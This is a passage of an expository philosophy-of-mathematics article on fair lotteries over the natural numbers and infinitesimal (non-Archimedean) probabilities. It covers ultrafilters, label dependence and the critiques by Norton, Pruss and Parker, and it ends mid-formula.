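# Fair infinite lotteries with infinitesimal probabilities: the objection that the odds depend on the labels

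## How a lottery on all the natural numbers gets infinitesimal probabilities

A fair infinite lottery draws exactly one ticket from a countably infinite set, and every ticket has the same chance of winning. The tickets can be numbered with the natural numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Philosophers also call it the de Finetti lottery, after the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti, or God's lottery. Standard probability theory contains no function that describes such a draw, even though the idea seems clear enough and most people would put the chance of an odd winning number at one half.

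The mathematician Vieri Benci and the philosophers Leon Horsten and Sylvia Wenmackers give each ticket in a fair lottery on the natural numbers an infinitesimal probability, a number greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every natural number n. Their general theory is called non-Archimedean probability (NAP). Critics object that its odds depend on which number each ticket carries and on an arbitrary mathematical choice. Both kinds of dependence come from the steps that lead from infinitely many tickets to a probability.

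Nobody will ever hold a lottery on all the natural numbers, but Wenmackers and Horsten (2010) reply in *Fair infinite lotteries* that a perfectly fair draw among n tickets is also an idealisation, and a useful one. They add that the infinite case arises in probabilistic number theory.

### Why the standard theory fails

The standard theory of probability rests on axioms that Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933. Probabilities are real numbers between 0 and 1, and the probability that some outcome or other occurs is 1. Under finite additivity, if A and B exclude each other, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities. Countable additivity extends this rule to an infinite list of mutually exclusive events, whose probabilities are added as an infinite series.

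Under the standard axioms of probability, the tickets cannot all have the same real-valued probability ε. If ε is positive, however small, some natural number n makes n × ε greater than 1, which finite additivity alone rules out. At one in a million per ticket, for example, the first 1,000,001 tickets have a joint probability above 1. If ε is zero, countable additivity makes the probability that some ticket wins equal to 0 + 0 + 0 + …, which is 0, although one ticket is certain to win. The axioms do allow unequal probabilities, such as 1/2 for ticket 1, 1/4 for ticket 2, 1/8 for ticket 3 and so on, which add up to exactly 1.

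Countable additivity is the obvious assumption to drop, since it was never firmly justified. Kolmogorov wrote that he limited himself "arbitrarily" to models that satisfy the axiom behind it. *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, a survey chapter by Wenmackers, recounts de Finetti's complaint that nobody had given a real justification for it. De Finetti required only finite additivity instead. Each ticket then has probability zero, and so does every finite set of tickets, while the whole set still has probability 1.

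Finite additivity alone does not determine the probability of drawing an even number. Asymptotic density, a notion from number theory, is a natural source of values. The density of a set A is the limit, where it exists, of the fraction of the first n natural numbers that belong to A as n grows. The even numbers have density 1/2, the multiples of k have density 1/k, and any single number has density 0. The primes and the perfect squares also have density 0, even though there are infinitely many of each, because they make up a shrinking share of the first n numbers that approaches zero.

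Some sets have no density. Wenmackers and Horsten give the example of the numbers with an even number of binary digits: 2 and 3, then 8 to 15, then 32 to 63, and so on. Ten of the first 15 numbers belong to this set, ten of the first 31, and 42 of the first 63. The share keeps swinging between roughly one third and two thirds, so it has no limit. Mathematicians can extend density to every set of natural numbers by using generalised limits, which give a value even to a sequence like this one. The extended function makes de Finetti's suggestion precise, but it is still only finitely additive.

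Giving every ticket probability zero causes several problems, which Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2016) list in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, the philosophical companion to their mathematical paper. The chance that ticket 1 wins, given that the winner is ticket 1, 2 or 3, ought to be 1/3, but the usual formula divides 0 by 0. A single ticket has an expected value of zero whatever the prize, so its owner should not care about keeping it. Someone who learns that ticket 7 has won cannot update in the ordinary way, because a probability that starts at zero stays at zero. Wenmackers adds that zero probabilities do not show that the lottery is fair. In finite lotteries where the even numbers are together twice as likely as the odd ones, each ticket's chance also goes to zero as the number of tickets grows.

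De Finetti knew that infinitesimals were an alternative but dismissed them as "a useless complication of language" (quoted in Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers 2011, *Non-Archimedean Probability*). The case for using them starts from the point where countable additivity fails. In a fair lottery with n tickets, each ticket has probability 1/n, and the total, n × 1/n, is 1 for every n. As n grows, the total stays at 1, but each ticket's probability tends to 0, and adding zeros cannot give 1. Taking the limit of 1/n alone loses the fact that the chances shrink exactly in step with the growing number of tickets. A number system that kept the whole sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … would preserve that fact.

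### Four intuitions about lotteries

Wenmackers and Horsten begin with four things that hold of every finite lottery:

- FAIR: no ticket has a better chance than any other.
- ALL: every combination of tickets has a probability.
- SUM: the probability of a combination comes from adding up the chances of the tickets in it.
- LABEL: which ticket carries which number makes no difference to the chances.

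Asymptotic density satisfies FAIR but not ALL. Its extension to every set satisfies both, but violates SUM when a combination contains infinitely many tickets. Wenmackers and Horsten insist on FAIR, aim to keep ALL and SUM too, and give up LABEL.

FAIR, ALL and SUM together rule out both zero and every positive real number as a ticket's probability, so that probability has to be infinitesimal. In a finite lottery, each ticket's probability is 1 divided by the number of tickets, which suggests dividing 1 by the number of natural numbers. Georg Cantor's infinite cardinal numbers, the usual measure of infinite sets, can't be used for this because they have no reciprocals. But non-standard analysis, which the logician Abraham Robinson founded in the 1960s, contains infinite numbers that have reciprocals.

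### From a sequence of fractions to one number

Let A be the set of even numbers. If we go through the tickets in order, writing 1 for each ticket in A and 0 for each ticket outside it, we get 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … The running total is 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, …, and its n-th term, #(A ∩ {1, …, n}), is the number of members of A among the first n tickets. Dividing each term by its position gives the shares 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, … The asymptotic density of A is the limit of these shares. Wenmackers and Horsten instead treat the entire sequence of shares as a single number.

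For that they need a rule for when two sequences stand for the same number. A difference at finitely many positions should not matter. Differences at infinitely many positions are harder, and a free ultrafilter settles all such cases at once. It is a rule U that sorts every set of positions into "counts" or "does not count", subject to four conditions:

- The empty set does not count.
- If two sets count, their overlap counts.
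- If a set does not count, its complement does.
- No finite set counts.

Two sequences stand for the same number when the positions where they agree form a set that counts. One number is smaller than another when the positions where its sequence has the smaller term form a set that counts. Addition, multiplication and division work term by term.

Without the ban on finite sets, the infinite lottery could reduce to an ordinary finite one. For example, the rule that a set of positions counts exactly when it contains position 7 meets all the other conditions, but it makes the finite set {7} count. Two sequences are then equal exactly when their seventh terms are equal, so the lottery becomes an ordinary one with seven tickets. Under a free ultrafilter, no single position decides whether two sequences are equal. The set of positions from 1 to 1,000 does not count, so the set of positions from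 1,001 onwards does.

The conditions do not determine whether the even positions or the odd positions count, because both sets are infinite. Exactly one of them does. If neither counted, the condition on complements would fail, and if both counted, their overlap would count too, but it is empty. We cannot settle the question by checking a particular free ultrafilter, because the proof that free ultrafilters exist relies on the Axiom of Choice, and mathematicians have shown that no explicit example is possible.

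With U in place, the probability of any set A of tickets is

P(A) = [ #(A ∩ {1, …, n}) / n ] modulo U,

where the square brackets turn the sequence of shares into one number. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … also stands for a number, and its name is α (alpha). It is larger than any natural number m, since its terms exceed m at all but finitely many positions. It represents the size of the set of natural numbers. Its reciprocal 1/α, the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, is positive at every position and drops below 1/m from position m + 1 onwards, so it is an infinitesimal.

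### The values

The shares of ticket 5 are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1/5, 1/6, 1/7, … They differ from the sequence for 1/α only in the first four positions, which form a finite set, so P({5}) = 1/α. The same reasoning gives 1/α for every other ticket, as FAIR requires. A set of six tickets has probability 6/α. The set of all tickets except ticket 5 has the share (n − 1)/n from position 5 onwards, so its probability is 1 − 1/α. None of these values depends on the choice of U.

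For the even numbers, the choice of which positions count does matter. When n is even, exactly half of the first n numbers are even. When n is odd, the share is 1/2 − 1/(2n), because there is one more odd number than even. If the even positions count, the evens and the odds each have probability 1/2. If the odd positions count, the evens have probability 1/2 − 1/(2α) and the odds 1/2 + 1/(2α). Wenmackers and Horsten trace this advantage to the fact that 1 comes before 2. In a theory where each ticket has some weight, that first ticket can make the odd numbers more probable than the evens.

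| Set of tickets | Probability if even positions count | Probability if odd positions count | Standard part |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ticket | 1/α | 1/α | 0 |
| All but one | 1 − 1/α | 1 − 1/α | 1 |
| Even numbers | 1/2 | 1/2 − 1/(2α) | 1/2 |
| Odd numbers | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/(2α) | 1/2 |

The last column gives the standard part, the real number infinitely close to a given finite non-standard number. Taking it rounds off infinitesimals. If a set has an asymptotic density, the standard part of its probability equals that density, whichever free ultrafilter one uses. So the real-valued solution is the infinitesimal one rounded off, and the rounding explains why it fails SUM. Rounding each ticket's probability down to 0 introduces an error of 1/α, and over α tickets these errors add up to α × 1/α = 1, the total probability.

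It is less clear whether the new function fully rescues SUM. The function is not countably additive, because an ordinary infinite series of infinitesimals has no defined sum. Wenmackers and Horsten instead add up the chances of the first n tickets for every n and let the resulting sequence represent a single number. For the whole lottery that number is 1, as it should be. But the sum now runs over the positions 1, …, α in a non-standard extension of the natural numbers, a much longer list than the list of tickets. This is a reasonable way to extend finite addition to the infinite case, but it differs from adding the tickets' chances one after another, which is how some readers may have understood SUM.

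### The general theory

The method so far relies on the natural numbers coming in an order, with a first n tickets for every n. NAP drops this restriction and covers draws from the fractions or the real numbers, and infinite sequences of coin tosses. In the version of Benci and colleagues from 2016 it has five axioms:

- Domain and range: every set of outcomes has a probability, whose value lies in an ordered number system that contains the real numbers.
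- Regularity: every possible event has a probability greater than zero, and the impossible event has probability zero.
- Normalisation: the set of all outcomes has probability 1.
- Additivity: the probabilities of two events that exclude each other add up.
- Continuity: the probability of A given any non-empty finite set of outcomes is a real number, and the probability of A is the limit of these conditional probabilities as the finite sets grow towards the whole.

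In NAP, the continuity axiom replaces countable additivity. Benci and colleagues proved in 2011 that Kolmogorov's own continuity axiom is equivalent to a similar principle about conditional probabilities, so the two theories differ in the kind of limit they use. Kolmogorov uses the ordinary limit, while NAP uses one that comes from an ultrafilter and exists for every event.

A model requires a sample space, which is the set of possible outcomes, a positive real weight for each outcome, and an ultrafilter on the finite subsets of the sample space. The probability of A given a finite set λ is the total weight of the outcomes that A and λ share, divided by the total weight of λ. In a fair lottery all weights are equal, so this is the share of λ that belongs to A. The ultrafilter then turns these fractions, one for each λ, into a single number. To guarantee regularity, the collection of finite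 sets containing any given outcome must belong to the ultrafilter. The lottery of Wenmackers and Horsten is the case in which all weights are 1 and the collection of sets {1, …, n} belongs to the ultrafilter.

Such a model lets us calculate conditional probabilities among finitely many tickets as ratios, which is impossible when every ticket has probability zero. The probability of ticket 1, given that the winner is among tickets 1, 2 and 3, is 1/α divided by 3/α, or 1/3. The model also distinguishes unfair lotteries from fair ones. If every even ticket has weight 2 and every odd ticket weight 1, each even ticket is exactly twice as probable as each odd one, although both chances are infinitesimal.

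The sample space and the weights fully describe a fair lottery on the natural numbers, but defining a probability function also requires an ultrafilter. *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability* (2016) points out that, strictly speaking, P should carry the ultrafilter as an index. The description therefore fits a family of NAP functions that differ only in their ultrafilters.

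## Whether a fair lottery may depend on how its tickets are numbered

The probability of a set of tickets comes from counting its members among the first n tickets, so it depends on the order of the tickets. But a fair draw doesn't require any particular order. The numbers only tell the tickets apart, and whoever printed the tickets could have numbered them differently. Renumbering leaves each ticket's chance at 1/α, but it can change the probability of an infinite set of tickets from about 1/2 to about 1/3.

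### A relabelling that changes the chances

Suppose someone lists the tickets in this order:

1, 2, 5, 3, 9, 4, 13, 6, 17, 7, 21, 8, …

The odd places hold 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on, the numbers that leave remainder 1 on division by 4. The even places hold all the other numbers in increasing order. Every ticket appears exactly once, so we can renumber each ticket by its place in the list. Ticket 5 becomes number 3, ticket 3 becomes number 4 and ticket 9 becomes number 5.

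The first twelve tickets on this list include four with even old numbers (2, 4, 6 and 8) and six from the set {1, 5, 9, …}. In the usual order, the first twelve include six evens and three members of {1, 5, 9, …}. The difference persists however far the count goes. The set {1, 5, 9, …} fills all the odd places on the list, so its share tends to 1/2. The tickets with even old numbers fill two out of every three even places and no odd places, so their share tends to 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

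Each individual ticket's chance of winning is unchanged. Ticket 9 is now in fifth place, where ticket 5 was before, but every place has the same chance, 1/α.

| Set of tickets (old numbers) | Usual order | New list |
|---|---|---|
| One ticket | 1/α | 1/α |
| Evens | about 1/2 | about 1/3 |
| Odds | about 1/2 | about 2/3 |
| {1, 5, 9, …} | about 1/4 | about 1/2 |

"About" means to within an infinitesimal. Both columns satisfy FAIR, so FAIR gives no reason to prefer one to the other. A more extreme list, with one even ticket after every 99 odd ones, gives the even tickets a combined probability of 1/100.

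The real-valued theory has the same problem. *On the limits of comparing subset sizes within ℕ* (Wenmackers 2024) points out that asymptotic density assumes the usual order of the natural numbers, and that counting them in another order can produce a different limit. Each value marked "about" in the table is an exact density once we round off the infinitesimals.

### Why no probability function escapes

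No finitely additive function that gives every set of tickets a probability can give the evens the same probability under every numbering. Label independence means that two sets have the same chance whenever a relabelling carries one onto the other. Combining it with the other two conditions leads to a contradiction in three steps.

1. Sort the tickets into four classes by their remainder on division by 4: {1, 5, 9, …}, {2, 6, 10, …}, {3, 7, 11, …} and {4, 8, 12, …}. For any two classes, some relabelling swaps them and leaves the other tickets alone. All four therefore have the same probability, and since together they make up the whole lottery, each has 1/4.
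2. Swapping 1 with 2, 3 with 4, 5 with 6 and so on exchanges the odds and the evens, so each of these has probability 1/2.
3. The list above gives tickets 1, 5, 9, 13, … the new numbers 1, 3, 5, 7, … It carries the first class onto all the odds, so 1/4 would have to equal 1/2.

The philosopher of science John Norton sets out this argument in the book chapter *Infinite Lottery Machines* (2021) and credits an earlier version to Paul Bartha. The argument applies whether the probabilities are real numbers or include infinitesimals.

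In a footnote, Wenmackers and Horsten give a shorter argument for the same conclusion, but it fails. They say that label independence would give the evens, the odds and the set of all tickets the same probability. The even numbers do correspond one-to-one with all the natural numbers, but a relabelling cannot use that correspondence, because giving every number to an even ticket would leave none for the odd tickets. Label independence therefore does not imply that the evens are as probable as the whole set. The argument needs sets that, like the four classes, leave infinitely many tickets outside.

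Alexander Pruss (2020), in the blog post *Label independence and lotteries*, shows that the problem does not depend on wild relabellings that nobody could write down. The proof uses only sets defined by remainders on division by 4 and relabellings given by simple arithmetic, and it does not need numerical probabilities. Pruss assumes that these relabellings preserve likelihood, that "at least as likely as" is transitive, and that any such set or its complement is more likely than the empty set. Pruss also assumes a very weak form of additivity, that if two disjoint sets are each more likely than the empty set, their union is more likely than at least one of them. These assumptions conflict, because the evens, the multiples of 4 and the remaining evens all come out equally likely, although the evens are the union of the other two.

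### Three demands that finite lotteries run together

"No ticket is favoured" can mean at least three things, and in a finite lottery nobody has to choose between them.

The weakest requirement is that every ticket has the same chance. Given finite additivity, this is equivalent to requiring that relabelling finitely many tickets never changes a probability. Such a relabelling replaces finitely many members of a set with equally many others, each with the same chance. Conversely, if swapping two tickets changes no probability, the two must be equally likely. NAP meets this requirement.

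A stronger demand is that shifting the labels leave every probability unchanged. In a lottery over all the integers, positive and negative, adding 1 to every number is a relabelling, whereas on the natural numbers it would leave the number 1 unused. This shift carries {1, 2, 3, …} onto {2, 3, 4, …}, which is the same set without ticket 1. If the two sets have the same probability, additivity gives ticket 1 a probability of zero, and regularity fails. *Non-Classical Probabilities Invariant Under Symmetries* (Pruss 2020) works out in general when such conflicts arise. Its results imply that a real-valued, finitely additive probability on the integers can be invariant under every shift. They also allow a shift-invariant system of conditional probabilities, in which ticket 1 has a chance of 1/3 given that the winner is 1, 2 or 3, even though its unconditional probability is zero. Such conditional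 probabilities are one of the advantages claimed for infinitesimals, but they are available without infinitesimals and with more symmetry.

Full label independence is the strongest demand, and it defeats every finitely additive function that covers all sets.

| Demand | Real-valued, finitely additive | NAP |
|---|---|---|
| Single tickets have equal chances | Can hold, with each at 0 | Holds, with each at 1/α |
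| Shifts of the integers change nothing | Can hold | Fails |
| No relabelling changes anything | Fails | Fails |

The label-dependence that is specific to infinitesimal probabilities is therefore itself infinitesimal. If we count the integers in windows from −n to n, a shift by one step changes a set's count by at most 1, so its probability changes by at most the chance of one ticket. Swapping the odds and the evens doesn't change their real-valued probabilities, because both sets have density 1/2, but under some NAP functions it moves an advantage of 1/α from one set to the other. The jump from 1/2 to 1/3 is far larger than any infinitesimal, but followers of de Finetti who use asymptotic density have to explain it too.

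### What "without favour" means

Wenmackers and Horsten think one must choose between LABEL and the laws of probability, and they give up LABEL. They admit that this causes some discomfort, and they compare their position to Cantor's. He had to give up the intuition that a whole is always larger than its parts in order to have a theory of infinite size. They don't think anyone should expect an infinite lottery to keep every feature of a finite one.

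Norton makes the opposite choice. His model of a fair device in *Infinite Lottery Machines* is an American roulette wheel with 38 pockets. If the wheel is well made, the croupier can rearrange the numbers in any way without making it less fair. For Norton, choosing without favour means label independence, so an infinite lottery that lacks it is not fair. He thinks the only case for additivity is that we are used to it. Norton (2017) had already argued this in *How to built an infinite lottery machine*, where he criticised Bartha, as well as Wenmackers and Horsten, for giving up the wrong principle.

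The roulette wheel doesn't settle whether a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets must meet the strong demand of full label independence or only the weak demand that single tickets have equal chances. On a wheel with 38 pockets, every rearrangement moves only finitely many numbers, so equal chances for single pockets already guarantee full label independence. The wheel is therefore equally good evidence for both demands.

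Norton's better argument is that anyone who insists on a probability function has changed the problem. The chapter compares the usual numbering with one that gives the odd numbers to {1, 5, 9, …}, as the list above does. A probability based on either numbering looks biased by the other. Under the usual numbering, the tickets that are odd in the new one have probability 1/4 and the rest have 3/4. Norton prints the same figures for the other direction, 1/4 for the old odds and 3/4 for the old evens, but this is a slip, because the old odds include {1, 5, 9, …}, which already has probability 1/2 under the new numbering. If each group of tickets keeps its order, the correct values are 2/3 and 1/3. Each numbering still looks biased by the other, so choosing one adds a condition that "fair infinite lottery" does not contain.

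Whether that counts as changing the problem depends on how the problem is stated. *An Infinite Lottery Paradox* (Norton and Parker 2021) stipulates that the chance of a set depends only on how many tickets are in the set and how many are outside it. Under that stipulation, NAP answers a different question. If "fair" means only that each ticket has the same chance, NAP answers the question as asked, though it needs extra information to do so.

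The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought such information must always come first. In a passage that Norton quotes, Jaynes says that the probability of an even integer can take any value between 0 and 1, depending on the limiting process, and that the question has no meaning until someone specifies that process. Norton replies that science sometimes presents infinite collections with no preferred order. His example is eternal inflation, a cosmological theory with infinitely many "pocket universes". Physicists have struggled to say how probable each kind of universe is because the collection has no preferred order.

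Yet some imaginable lotteries do come with an order. Norton's own simplest design measures the position of a quantum particle whose wave spreads evenly over infinitely many equal intervals of space, which lie side by side. A defender of NAP could count outwards from some point, but would still need a reason for choosing that point and how fast to count in each direction.

### Chances that do not add up

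Having dropped additivity, Norton replaces probabilities with a scale of chances that depends only on the sizes of a set and its complement:

- A set of n tickets has chance Vₙ, which we may read as "unlikely".
- A set that contains all but n tickets has chance V₋ₙ, or "likely".
- Every infinite set with an infinite complement has the same chance V∞, "as likely as not".

The empty set and the whole lottery are the two ends of the scale. Label independence determines only which sets have equal chances. Ranking those chances, from V₁ and V₂ up through V∞ to V₋₂ and V₋₁, also requires assuming that adding tickets to a set never makes it less likely, and Norton needs further assumptions to make every step a strict increase. To connect the scale with expectations, Norton adds a rule that outcomes with chance Vₙ generally do not happen and outcomes with chance V₋ₙ generally do. We should therefore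 expect the winning number to exceed a million, or any other number named in advance. NAP supports essentially the same expectation, because it gives the first million tickets an infinitesimal probability.

The two theories differ on infinite sets. On Norton's scale, a power of ten is as likely to win as a number that is not a power of ten. In N independent draws, getting only multiples of 100 is as likely as getting none, so the frequencies cannot reveal an underlying probability of 1/100. The multiples of 4 are also as likely as the even numbers, although the even numbers include all of them and infinitely many others.

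The philosopher Matthew Parker rejects that last result. Someone who holds all the even tickets wins whenever the holder of the multiples of 4 would have won, and may also win in other cases, so a notion of chance that treats the two holdings alike leaves out something anybody would want to know. *Comparative Infinite Lottery Logic* (Parker 2020) therefore replaces numerical chances with the relation "at most as likely as". A set of tickets is always less likely than any larger set that contains it, and relabelling the tickets never changes the relation. However, many sets become incomparable. Parker's logic does not rank the evens against the odds, because neither contains the other, so Parker has to give up the common intuition that they are about equally likely.

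It is also debatable how much label independence this logic keeps. It keeps a weaker kind, since if the multiples of 4 are less likely than the evens, they remain so after we relabel both sets in the same way. The stronger kind, which produced the contradiction above, requires a set to be as likely as any set that a relabelling turns it into. Parker gives this up, because a relabelling can turn the evens into the multiples of 4, and he does not count the two as equally likely. Pruss distinguishes the two kinds and argues that the weaker one does not fully capture our intuitions about symmetry.

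One way to keep both the strong reading and additivity is to leave most sets without a probability. In another blog post, Pruss recalls a suggestion by the philosopher Peter van Inwagen: finite sets have probability 0, sets that leave out only finitely many tickets have probability 1, and all other sets have none. Pruss proves that this is the only real-valued, finitely additive assignment that stays the same under every relabelling and gives single tickets a probability. With infinitesimals, we can instead give every set of n tickets the probability nε, for some infinitesimal ε, and every set that leaves out n tickets the probability 1 − nε. Infinitesimal chances are therefore compatible with full label independence. The conflict arises when ALL requires sets such as the evens to have a probability too.

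A more radical response would be to reject fair lotteries on countably many tickets as incoherent. *Fair Infinite Lotteries, Qualitative Probability, and Regularity* (2022) points out that an argument for doing so also applies to every other fair infinite lottery, whatever its size. The reasoning relies on a weak form of regularity, stated in terms of comparative confidence. Regularity is controversial, so the paper also offers a new argument for this weak form.

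### One-to-one correspondence and the fixed sample space

Benci and colleagues defend the loss of LABEL in two ways. First, they deny that sets in one-to-one correspondence must be equally probable. Two principles about size both hold for finite sets: sets that match one-to-one are equally large, and a whole is larger than any of its parts. For infinite sets the principles conflict, so one must be rejected. Cantor kept the first, while NAP is based on the second, which in an additive theory is equivalent to regularity. They argue that if one-to-one correspondence guaranteed equal probability, a random point between 0 and 1 would be as likely to fall in the lower half of the interval as in the whole interval.

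This example counts only against a stronger principle than Norton's label independence, which also requires the complements to match, and the complement of the whole interval is empty. The example can be repaired by using the lower quarter and the lower half of the interval, since a permutation of the points carries one onto the other. But the critics can accept the repaired version. Pruss, replying to a reader who raised the case of the real numbers, says that such a draw is not really a fair lottery, because the structure of the real numbers matters to it. Norton and Parker likewise say that their condition about set sizes does not extend to darts thrown at a board. Points have distances between them, while lottery tickets, as the critics conceive them, have only their identity. The example therefore shows that matching fails as a general test, but leaves open whether it holds for tickets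 without structure.

The second defence is that probabilities make sense only within a fixed sample space. In an example from Benci and colleagues, someone removes one ticket from an urn of infinitely many before the draw. If we keep the original numbering and condition on the missing ticket not winning, each remaining ticket has probability 1/(α − 1). If we renumber the remaining tickets 1, 2, 3, …, each has probability 1/α. The values differ because the same numbers now stand for different tickets, and a contradiction appears only if we mix the two descriptions.

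Benci and colleagues give the same answer to an argument by the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin infinitely many times. The probability that every toss lands heads is half the probability that every toss from the second onwards lands heads. But the tosses from the second onwards are a copy of the whole sequence that starts one toss later, so the two probabilities should be equal, which is possible only if both are zero. They reply that the equality holds only between two models that start counting at different tosses, not within a single model.

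Parker (2018), in *Symmetry arguments against regular probability*, objects that Williamson never switched models. The premise is that physically identical events should have the same probability in any single accurate model. Parker supports it by assuming that the laws of physics are the same at all times and places, and that chances depend only on those laws and on local circumstances. Keeping regularity requires denying one of these two assumptions.

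Parker also describes a case that involves only one dart throw. A circle has an endless sequence of marked points, each one radian past the last, and no two coincide. Turning the circle by one radian carries the set of points onto the same set without its first point. If the dart is equally likely to hit a set and its rotated copy, the first point has probability zero. Fixing the sample space does not avoid this result, because the case already uses a single probability function on a single sample space. A defender of infinitesimals must say that no dart throw could be perfectly symmetric, which is awkward for anyone who accepts a perfectly fair infinite lottery. Although this argument counts against the part–whole principle, *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes* (2025) notes that a later paper by Parker argues for chances that respect it.

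The fixed sample space is a better defence against the relabelling of the natural numbers. One person counts in the usual order and gives the evens a probability of about 1/2. Another counts along the list 1, 2, 5, 3, 9, 4, … and gives them about 1/3. Each has a consistent model, and they contradict each other only if both claim to have the one correct description of the same lottery. Benci and colleagues don't claim this. They call "a fair and countable lottery" a highly underdetermined specification, and accept that different labellings can lead to different probabilities in infinite cases. This protects NAP from inconsistency, but it gives no reason to choose 1/2 over 1/3 when the tickets have no order.

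## Whether the choice of ultrafilter is arbitrary, and whether that matters

Even if everyone numbers the tickets in the same order, the probability of a set can still depend on the free ultrafilter, the rule that decides which sets of positions count as large. Wenmackers and Horsten knew this and thought it did little harm. They wrote that another ultrafilter gives a function "with the same standard part but infinitesimal differences", and gave the odd and even numbers as an example. The standard part is indeed the same for every set with an asymptotic density, but it can differ for some sets without one.

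### A set whose probability can be almost anything

The factorial n! is the product 1 × 2 × … × n. Let S be the set of whole numbers from 3 to 6, 25 to 120, 721 to 5,040 and so on, with each block starting just after (2k)! and ending at (2k+1)!. The blocks and the gaps between them grow so fast that each one contains more numbers than come before it.

| Tickets counted | Members of S among them | Share |
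|---|---|---|
| 3! = 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 4! = 24 | 4 | 0.17 |
| 5! = 120 | 100 | 0.83 |
| 6! = 720 | 100 | 0.14 |
| 7! = 5,040 | 4,420 | 0.88 |
| 8! = 40,320 | 4,420 | 0.11 |

Up to position (2k+1)!, S's share of the tickets is at least 1 − 1/(2k+1), and up to position (2k)! it is at most 1/(2k). Any infinite set of positions belongs to some free ultrafilter. The probability of S is therefore infinitely close to 1 if the chosen ultrafilter contains {3!, 5!, 7!, …}, and infinitely close to 0 if it contains {4!, 6!, 8!, …}.

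The probability of S can also have any standard part r between 0 and 1. The n-th ticket changes the share by at most 1/n, so as the share rises and falls, it passes closer and closer to r. We can pick the position where it is closest to r in each swing and choose an ultrafilter that contains the set of these positions.

Kremer published a result of this sort in 2014. According to Benci and colleagues, it shows that there is a set whose probability can have any rational number between 0 and 1 as its standard part. Kremer adds that "maybe this indeterminacy is a feature, not a bug", since nobody has a firm intuition about the chance of such a set. That seems fair for S, because "it depends how you take the limit" would be a sensible answer if someone asked for the chance that the winning number lies in one of these blocks.

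Extra conditions on the ultrafilter do not necessarily remove the arbitrariness. Wenmackers and Horsten consider requiring α to be a multiple of every natural number, which means that for each m the positions divisible by m count. The evens and the odds then each have probability exactly 1/2, and the multiples of m have probability exactly 1/m. They see no convincing reason to impose this condition, and it would not settle the probability of S. Every factorial from m! onwards is a multiple of m, so the condition holds whether the positions 3!, 5!, 7!, … count or the positions 4!, 6!, 8!, … do.

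The real-valued theory has the same problem if it gives every set a probability. Once we round off the infinitesimals, different ultrafilters can yield different extensions of asymptotic density. A follower of de Finetti who wants a value for S therefore has the same range to choose from, though one who is content with density can leave S without a probability.

### Relabelling as a change of ultrafilter

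Renumbering the tickets can change the probability of the evens by far more than an infinitesimal, but choosing a different ultrafilter on the positions cannot. This difference disappears in the general theory of NAP, because the ultrafilter there sorts collections of finite sets of tickets, and these sets need not follow any order.

Take a relabelling π that sends each ticket x to π(x). Applied to every member of a finite set λ, it produces a finite set π(λ) of the same size, and

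|π(A) ∩ π(λ)| / |π(λ)| = |A ∩ λ| / |λ|.

The share of A in λ is thus the share of π(A) in π(λ). Applying π to every collection in an ultrafilter U gives another ultrafilter, πU, which still meets the condition that guarantees regularity. The probability of π(A) under πU is the probability of A under U. The relabelled lottery therefore has the same sample space and the same equal weights, and differs only in its ultrafilter.

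The list 1, 2, 5, 3, 9, 4, … from the previous section is an example. An ultrafilter that contains the collection {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, … gives the evens a probability of about 1/2. One that contains {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 5}, {1, 2, 5, 3}, … gives them about 1/3, although no ticket has changed its number. NAP's axioms allow both. Benci and colleagues say in a footnote that, in a fair lottery on the natural numbers, the sets whose probabilities vary with the ultrafilter by more than an infinitesimal are those without a density. This holds only if we require the ultrafilter to contain the collection of sets {1, …, n}, and that requirement depends on the usual numbering.

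Every relabelling therefore amounts to a change of ultrafilter, but most changes of ultrafilter do not come from a relabelling, because there are more ultrafilters than relabellings. The natural numbers have as many relabellings as there are real numbers, and as many ultrafilters as there are sets of real numbers, which is a larger infinity.

### Whether anyone can specify the infinitesimals

The philosopher Adam Elga raised an early version of the arbitrariness objection in 2004, asking why we should prefer one infinite number to another as the size of the lottery if any of them could serve. Wenmackers and Horsten answer that α is special because it stands for the size of the set of natural numbers, and the rest of the system is built around it. They concede that the arbitrariness then lies in the choice of ultrafilter.

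Alan Hájek and Kenny Easwaran raised a different worry, that nobody can specify which system of hyperreal numbers (real numbers extended with infinitesimals and infinite numbers) supplies the probabilities. Bottazzi and Katz (2020) reply in *Infinite lotteries, spinners, and the applicability of hyperreals* that such a system can be specified. Vladimir Kanovei and Saharon Shelah explicitly defined a particular hyperreal field in 2004. Under suitable assumptions about infinite sets, there are also "saturated" hyperreal fields, which are so rich that any two of the same size are copies of each other.

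One must specify not only the field but also the infinitesimal that each ticket gets. Pruss (2025), in *Hyperreal infinitesimal probabilities and definability*, proves that the standard axioms of set theory, including the Axiom of Choice, cannot guarantee a definable pair of a hyperreal field and an infinitesimal in it. Such a pair would let us define a free ultrafilter. Rounding down the reciprocal of the infinitesimal gives an infinite whole number M, and the sets of positions whose hyperreal extensions contain M form a free ultrafilter. But the logician Robert Solovay showed that, if the standard axioms are consistent, they are also consistent with every definable set being measurable, and no free ultrafilter is measurable. Anyone who wants a definable infinitesimal must therefore add a further axiom, and Pruss notes that the axiom of constructibility is enough.

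Even a definable ultrafilter would do little to justify the lottery's probabilities. Its definition might imply that the set of odd positions belongs to the ultrafilter, which would make an odd number slightly more likely to win than an even one. But that advantage would follow from the definition alone, and we would learn nothing from it about the draw.

A related complaint is that NAP relies on objects whose existence nobody can prove constructively. Wenmackers and Horsten reply, citing Lauwers, that extending asymptotic density to every set is non-constructive too. Later work shows that assigning probabilities to all sets of natural numbers requires something like the Axiom of Choice even under much weaker conditions. This is a good reply to a rival who also wants ALL, but not to one who accepts plain asymptotic density, which needs no such axiom.

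### Other infinitesimals that would do as well

Pruss (2018), in *Underdetermination of infinitesimal probabilities*, agrees that one can specify a hyperreal field, and argues that the heart of the objection survives. Given any probability function P with infinitesimal values, choose a positive real number c other than 1 and define

P′(A) = st P(A) + c · (P(A) − st P(A)),

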